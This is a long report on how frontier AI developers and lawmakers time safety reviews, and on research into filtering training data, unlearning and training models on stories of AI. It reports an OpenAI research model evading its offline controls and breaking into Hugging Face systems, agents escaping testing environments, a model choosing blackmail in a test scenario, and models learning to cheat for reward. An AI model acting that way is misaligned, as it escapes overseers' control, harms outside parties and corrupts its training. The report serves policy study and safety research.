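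*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what company policies tend to share. This includes tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, and promises to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. The policies differ more in what triggers a review and who can overrule the reviewers.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI uses it only for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and handles lesser harms under other policies.

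A review under the framework usually starts with a planned deployment. OpenAI reviews every frontier model it intends to release, and any major new AI agent, even one that only its own staff will use. It reviews an existing model again before a big change in how people can use it, such as publishing the weights. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could be dangerous before release, it also picks a checkpoint to review during development.

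The review begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has already set a score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for slower but better evidence, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff must list the ways it could cause severe harm and show how well their safeguards work against each. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

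OpenAI needs those safeguards at different stages for different dangers. A model with "High" biological ability needs protection against misuse before external deployment. A model with High cyber ability needs that too, plus protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to get around the systems that monitor it. A model with High ability in AI research needs only tighter security. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of these three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

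If a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, these rules would let OpenAI's staff use it for months before anyone had to approve safeguards against misuse, though the company would have to protect the weights from theft. This delay is defensible if the main worry is malicious customers, but much less so if it is malicious employees.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a model by itself. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and doesn't have to wait for the group's advice. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board is therefore the only check in the framework that management can't overrule, but directors don't follow each model day to day, so their oversight depends heavily on what they ask to see.

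OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A competitor's decision could therefore change what OpenAI's reviewers have to require.

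### The promised rewrite and the three stages

A framework that mostly starts its reviews from planned deployments can easily miss a model that the company doesn't plan to release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model most responsible, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

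On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company considered the framework, written mostly in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own.

No replacement appears to have come out by early December. In mid-November OpenAI was still rating its newest models on the old scale, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry, and it also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement.

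The delay matters because OpenAI said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical and described the safeguards for that level in the same post. OpenAI may have kept to the letter of its rule, which was to halt until it had specified safeguards. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a standard shaped the safeguards if the company publishes it together with the model that has to meet it.

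OpenAI's three-stage account of 18 November is the best guide to its current practice. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. This is broader than the 2025 framework, which required safeguards before internal use only for models with certain dangerous abilities.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't think it can yet count on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether monitors would notice unsafe behavior. OpenAI also adds the public version's filters against cyber and biological misuse, according to 日本時事新聞. In theory, this closes most of the gap for the pathogen model, since staff would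 face the same filters as customers.

Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and re-examines alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour. Outside groups also test its most capable models.

The account is less clear about who carries out these reviews. The board committee oversees the process, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage, which leaves it unclear how often the group does so. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the reviews, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

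The first gate comes after research, the first of the three stages, so the model already exists by then. In September, OpenAI argued for a gate during RL training, which would fall within the research stage, but the company was still working on a framework for it.

### Anthropic's regular reports

Anthropic publishes much of its risk review on a regular schedule instead of at each release. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest found, took effect in July 2026 and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the models' dangers and safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones, either through serious misbehaviour or by automating research. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered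 automatically.

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also produce one if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misbehaviour or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a report in January, and its staff begin using a powerful new research model in March. In April, Anthropic concludes that the model is significantly riskier than its predecessors. It then has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis, so the public could learn about the risk in May, two months after staff started using the model. In the next full report, Anthropic must also assess whether the March decision to use the model still seems reasonable. Reviewers inside the company may well have examined the model earlier,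 because the policy also requires approval of relevant development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't set a date for that examination.

The 30-day rule also leaves out biology. An internal model that could help people make pathogens would not start the 30-day period for that reason alone, although releasing the same model publicly would require an analysis if the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic seems to assume, as OpenAI did in 2025, that biological misuse comes mainly from customers or people who steal the model.

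A company that reviews only at release may miss risks that build up gradually, for instance as staff give an existing model more access and more work. Calendar-based reports should catch these risks, and they don't have to be finished in the last week before a launch. However, they don't give anyone a specific point at which to refuse approval.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust normally receive the decision after it is made, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution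 to the risk relatively small. This requirement seems sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument especially tempting.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, so the people who approve it can't easily hide a bad argument from their colleagues. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers get 30 days to comment, and their comments can arrive after the company has decided. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

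Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of its policy, which committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that careful developers who stop while careless ones continue would lose their influence and let the careless ones set the pace. This may be true, but every leading company could use the same argument to justify continuing.

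Anthropic still has only one firm commitment to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Leading companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such evidence about its competitors.

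### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

Other developers use similar thresholds but attach different consequences. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company periodically tests models for early warning signs. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before external launch. For advanced levels of AI research ability, this version extended this review to large-scale internal deployment. Company committees make these decisions rather than one named executive.

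Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts earlier than most, with a planning step in which staff consider what threats a new model might make possible. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of these threats, Meta does not release it until the risk is reduced. If the model would uniquely enable the threat, Meta stops development. A leadership team makes these decisions after hearing from the research and product teams and other reviewers.

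xAI, now part of SpaceX, relied more on numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). To deploy a model, for example, it required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A clear number makes it easy to see whether a model passed, but this one would let through a model that lied in 49% of cases.

China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development, deployment or both. Chinese regulations in force since 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. They exempt research and development that the company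 doesn't offer to the public.

The table compares the main requirements. A dash means the framework requires little or nothing at that stage. The last four rows describe documents from 2025, which companies revise often, so some details may have changed.

| Developer | Before training | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | Monitoring, and safeguards for models at or forecast to reach Critical | Safety review first | Safety review first |
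| Anthropic | – | Approval of relevant development decisions, at no fixed point | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| Google DeepMind | – | Tests at intervals | Safety case at advanced levels of AI research ability | Safety case at critical capability levels |
| Meta | Planning step to identify threats | Testing, with a halt at the highest risk level | – | Leadership approval |
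| xAI | – | – | – | Scores within set limits |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | Possible suspension at a red line | – | Stronger safeguards at a yellow line |

### Where policy staff come in

These frameworks deal mostly with safety questions, and policy staff play a smaller role and join later. Meta's framework is the most explicit about that role, listing legal, policy, privacy and compliance staff among the people who may help assess a risk.

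OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It now handles political manipulation by setting rules for customers, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigating people who break them. A policy reviewer can write such a rule before release, but can enforce it only once people are using the model.

Policy staff also help decide who gets access. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI mentions special usage policies that reserve the most dangerous abilities for trusted users. These policies let the company treat a vaccine researcher and an attacker differently when they type the same request, but only at the end of development, when the model can already answer both.

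Legal staff have a formal role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that explains how the company complies with AI laws. The general counsel and the chief compliance officer can propose changes to it, the legal team oversees updates, and legal and compliance reviews check whether risk management follows it. These roles let lawyers influence the rules but don't give them a vote on a particular model.

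Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's requires anyone to approve the training data before a run begins. OpenAI lists data filtering as one of many possible safeguards. Anthropic comes closer with its plan for when models can automate AI research. It would keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for model behavior. This could catch a bad dataset quickly, though possibly after training on it had begun.

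### What sets off a legal duty

Lawmakers have mostly attached duties to events that an outsider can check, such as a release, an incident or the end of a year, rather than telling companies when to hold a particular review meeting.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Does it cover a model never released? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge (2024, voluntary) | Deployment, and training where appropriate | Yes, if the company considers it appropriate |
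| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (2025) | Amount of computing used in training, sale or release in the EU, serious incidents | During development, if the model is heading for the market; otherwise unclear |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Size of developer, release, serious incidents, regular summaries | Yes, for risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Size of developer, serious incidents | Probably, as in California |
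| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Size of developer, yearly audit from 2028 | Possibly, through the audit |
| White House Accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Fixed dates | Possibly, through internal controls |

The Seoul pledge calls for the earliest review but is the least binding. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether the earlier assessments are necessary. In its progress report, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework and described it as a guide to safe deployment.

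The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring review during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training computation, or after the developer learns that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must do a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose.

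A company could choose trigger points in the middle of training, for example each time the amount of computation doubles. OpenAI's examples are the release of an updated model and evidence that a model's risks have changed. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models, but it can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

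The EU's requirements for a model that never leaves the company are less clear. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its introductory text excludes models that a company uses for purely internal purposes. The same passage says that models with "systemic risk", its term for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company with a powerful internal model could therefore find support in the text for being either exempt or covered.

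California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks.

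California's SB 53 requires developers to review a new frontier model and publish the results by the time they release it. If a serious safety incident occurs, the developer has 15 days to report it. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, even before release. Developers don't need the state's approval at any stage.

The duty to follow a published framework gives some company promises legal force, but not necessarily the strongest ones. OpenAI's official framework for SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes its separate Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework sets a lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But it applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk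 is that a model will escape oversight. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is therefore unclear whether California could enforce either company's promise to halt or delay training under this law.

California is also using the courts to act on dangers before release. EconoTimes reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that AI agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents, and asked a court to order safeguards. If the state wins, companies may have to treat the testing stage as a legal risk even where no AI law sets a date for review.

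New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The deadline is shorter than California's, which helps the state respond, but reviewing a model after an incident is still late.

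Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who examines a company's practices, and not just one released model, could find problems at any stage. But a company might plan, train and release a model between audits.

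The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, nobody can say at which stage of development the auditors will do their reviews. Amodei notes that the accord also encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

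### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that legal duties apply earlier in model development. He says Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models, some of which are now law. His outline for legislation would keep those assessments and add testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build more powerful AI, and measures to control the pace of the whole field.

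The last two would change the timing of review most. Existing American laws let a company train any model, provided it publishes its framework and makes the required reports. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a risky training run, which would create a legal checkpoint before a model exists. The speed limits, which include the waiting period between models, are meant to stop AI systems from designing ever more capable successors faster than people can check them.

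Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The outline is therefore meant to slow the riskiest steps while development continues. It is still an early sketch. A government reviewer asked to block a run would have as little evidence as a company reviewer at the planning stage, and would probably know less about the model.

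David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs that their smaller rivals can't afford. The criticism has some merit, because a large company can pay for continuous monitoring like OpenAI's, or host a team of evaluators, more easily than a new one can. Leading companies would also benefit if a regulator allowed their training runs and later blocked a challenger's.

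Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, as California and New York do with their revenue thresholds. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller companies unnecessary compliance work. But a well-funded newcomer could be large enough to need approval and still too new to have a safety department, and a revenue threshold would protect it only until its sales passed that threshold. A power to block training would also bind Anthropic, probably more often than most developers, because it trains some of the most capable models. Its commercial interest in the plan is a good reason to examine who would bear the burden of each rule, but isn't evidence about whether reviewing a dangerous training run before it starts would work.

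## What changes when review begins with the training data?

For now, a data review usually happens only if the developer wants one. Reviewers decide which sources the model may learn from, what dangerous material to remove, and what text about AI systems to add.

The choice of sources is mostly a policy question. Reviewers ask whether the company obtained the data lawfully, because a regulator may order it to delete the model if it didn't. They also ask whether the company wants to train on material that is legal but unpleasant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking whole websites with a lot of adult or toxic content as common but not standard practice. Reviewers can settle these questions with a list of sources and some samples. Dangerous material is harder to deal with, because the same collection of biology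 papers can be useful to both doctors and attackers.

### How a filter works

A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered one to keep out knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, and *Deep Ignorance* describes their method in unusual detail.

The researchers began with a keyword screen, which needed little computing power. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A classifier, which is a small model that sorts text into categories, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to be dangerous. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. They removed documents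 that scored above a cutoff and replaced them with harmless science that the classifier had cleared, so that the training data would still contain about as much science as before.

Because the word screen handled most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

A filter can miss a dangerous document or remove a harmless one. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous documents but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million documents, it would catch 950 dangerous ones, miss 50, and throw out nearly 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter cutoff would miss fewer dangerous documents but throw out more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. In their strongest version, they skipped the classifier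 and dropped everything that failed the word screen, about 8% of the documents.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a filter works, and the only sure test is to train a model on the filtered data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on AI-written ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, scored best. But when they used it as a second check on real data and trained a model on what was left, that model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the AI-written examples.

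### What filtering does to dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues did this with several models of 6.9 billion weights each. The models learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and differed mainly in how that data was filtered. The researchers then gave them WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of this test right, while random guessing gets 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably harm their general knowledge or common sense.

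Next the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They used about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models whose dangerous knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

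That is a strong result for a small model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably run many thousands, and they expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. Building WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of the original questions right, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would keep a frontier model below a company's capability threshold.

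Anthropic's filtering had a smaller effect. With the best filter, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in other abilities. But the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to remove, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of it.

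Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge. They tried removing whole documents and removing single tokens, since a model can learn from a few relevant lines on an otherwise harmless page, as GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power, and as well as a token-filtered model with about one seven-thousandth.

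The limited public evidence from frontier companies is less encouraging. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. They add that companies seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was poor or the method itself fell short. Stella Biderman, who conceived *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this.

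### Removing the knowledge afterwards

Developers would have much less need to filter training data if they could train a model on everything, test it for dangerous knowledge, and then remove that knowledge. Researchers call this removal unlearning. Developers usually do it with further training that makes the model worse at one subject, while trying to preserve its performance on others.

So far, the effect of unlearning doesn't last. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have reversed leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing a well-known unlearning method took about one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning as overcoming token filtering. Document filtering did only 1.5 times better than unlearning, so a crude filter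 may not improve much on unlearning.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training set, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. The table gives their results in millions of tokens.

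| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training held up far better than unlearning afterwards, and the gap grew with model size. Suppression somewhat reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, but much less than their knowledge of medicine.

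Filtering alone looks very weak in Glarou and Jaggi's study. An attacker could undo it by training the model on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which improves as soon as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. The models and subject matter also differed, so neither figure can serve as a safety margin for a frontier model.

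Even 2 million tokens wouldn't delay a determined attacker for long. Because the suppression happens throughout pre-training, a developer who wants it still has to choose the forbidden subjects before the run starts.

### How text about AI affects behaviour

Training data also contains plenty of science fiction about murderous machines, and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A model might learn from this how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models of 6.9 billion weights each. One learned from ordinary data, and another from data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when a lot was at stake.

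They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself. The added data included documents matching some of the scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
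| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit survived post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

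The good examples didn't have to be in the training data from the start, which is the most useful result for deciding when to review. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before post-training gave a rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout. A developer could therefore wait until late in pre-training to decide whether to add them, and could change that decision without repeating the whole run.

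Choosing an answer in a short scenario is very different from doing real work, though, and the effect shrank when OpenAI tested it on a larger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers used 230,000 of Tice's documents for midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. They then trained the model to reason, without safety training, which might have made the comparison less clear.

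On Tice's own questions, the documents still had some effect in the expected direction. In ordinary chats, stories of good and bad AI had about the same effect, and the model behaved at least as well with either as with neither. When the model worked as an agent, the documents made no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more familiar to the model. It also acknowledges that using more documents, or adding them earlier, might have worked better.

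Anthropic had more success with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on text about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave and why, and on stories of AI systems living up to it. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns later. Two models with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on.

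But that influence can be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 110 billion weights in an invented world where the model assigns ships to trade routes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules instead of chasing profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When they later made it choose between fairness and profit, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

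When the fine-tuning was repeated with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter just 13% of the time. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a reviewer who only interviewed the model would probably have missed the change. Documents about rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated also had limited effect, raising compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

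Adding good examples to the training data still seems worthwhile, since it takes few resources. But reviewers who approve the examples can't assume the finished model will follow them, because a small amount of later training may override their effect.

### What a filter leaves behind

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that it looks up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it well. AI agents now routinely search the web, so they can find many such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That limits the extra danger but doesn't remove it, because a model can also explain a difficult paper and help a beginner apply it.

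Another defence, circuit breaking, stopped the models from using the passages. It is a form of post-training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous text. But circuit breaking and every combination of defences the researchers tried failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The models' ability to use supplied passages might even be useful to a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model by default and giving the model access to a database of sensitive papers only when it is working for a trusted user.

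A capable model may also work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. Developers of models that learn from DNA and protein sequences leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models, where researchers can recover it with common techniques.

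Removing more data would reduce these problems, but it would also remove more useful science. When Anthropic's filters were too aggressive, they did the most harm to ordinary chemistry and biology. A company that wanted its model to contain no knowledge of how to make a pathogen might have to remove so much biology that the model would be of little use to people who develop treatments.

### Choosing before anyone has seen the model

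Reviewers have to make this trade-off before there is a model to test, and Casper and colleagues warn that a bad filter may go unnoticed until the end of a long training run.

Developers can reduce this risk by trying the filter on small models first. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 chip-hours on the H100, a widely used AI chip. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each run would cost about $40,000, far less than a frontier run. Training two small models, one with the filter and one without, would give reviewers some evidence while they could still change the data.

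But tests on small models can overstate or understate the effect on larger ones. The large effects Tice found mostly disappeared in OpenAI's test. Baines and colleagues found that their documents didn't affect a model of 4 billion weights at any dose but did affect larger models. A trial at several sizes would show whether an effect grew or faded as models got larger, and reviewers would have more reason to trust an effect that grew.

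The two possible mistakes also differ in how hard they are to correct. If the filter removed too little, the developer has to rely on unlearning, which doesn't last, or repeat the training run. If it removed too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing documents. *DETER* suggests that a filtered model can catch up quickly, at least at predicting text, though these experiments didn't test whether it would recover all the useful science. A developer who keeps the removed documents therefore has some reason to remove more at first and restore material later. An attacker who finds suitable documents can also train an open-weight model on them.

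### Which risks suit a data review

Filtering training data works best against a known danger that depends on precise facts found in a small share of the documents. Help with biological weapons fits this description fairly well. Filtering is also more valuable for open-weight models, because users can switch off most other safeguards. A company that hosts its model can also filter the model's answers, so it gains less from removing the knowledge and has more reason to keep scientific material in the training data.

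Cyberattacks are a harder case because the knowledge needed to break into a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues don't think anyone yet knows how well filtering can separate the two.

Filtering toxic language out of the training data can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. They suspect that removing documents doesn't take away a model's ability to be rude or go along with a bad request, because neither requires precise knowledge. Filtering may also leave the model worse at recognising what it should refuse. The type of filter seems to matter too. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned this well, while those with document filtering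 refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Data review does little to catch behaviour that a model learns by trial and error. If cheating on a coding task earns a high reward, a model can learn to cheat through reinforcement learning even if its training data contained nothing about cheating. To catch that, reviewers have to examine the tasks, the rewards and the model's behaviour during training.

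## What changes when review takes place before and during a training run?

Before a training run starts, reviewers can rely only on forecasts. During the run they can test the model itself, but it keeps changing, so a reassuring result may no longer hold a month later.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers measure how badly it does this with a number called the loss, which falls fairly regularly as they use more computing power. They can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to a large model that they haven't trained yet. A common curve is

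*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is the amount of computation, *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation they used, and *a* and *b* come from the small models.

These forecasts can be very accurate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

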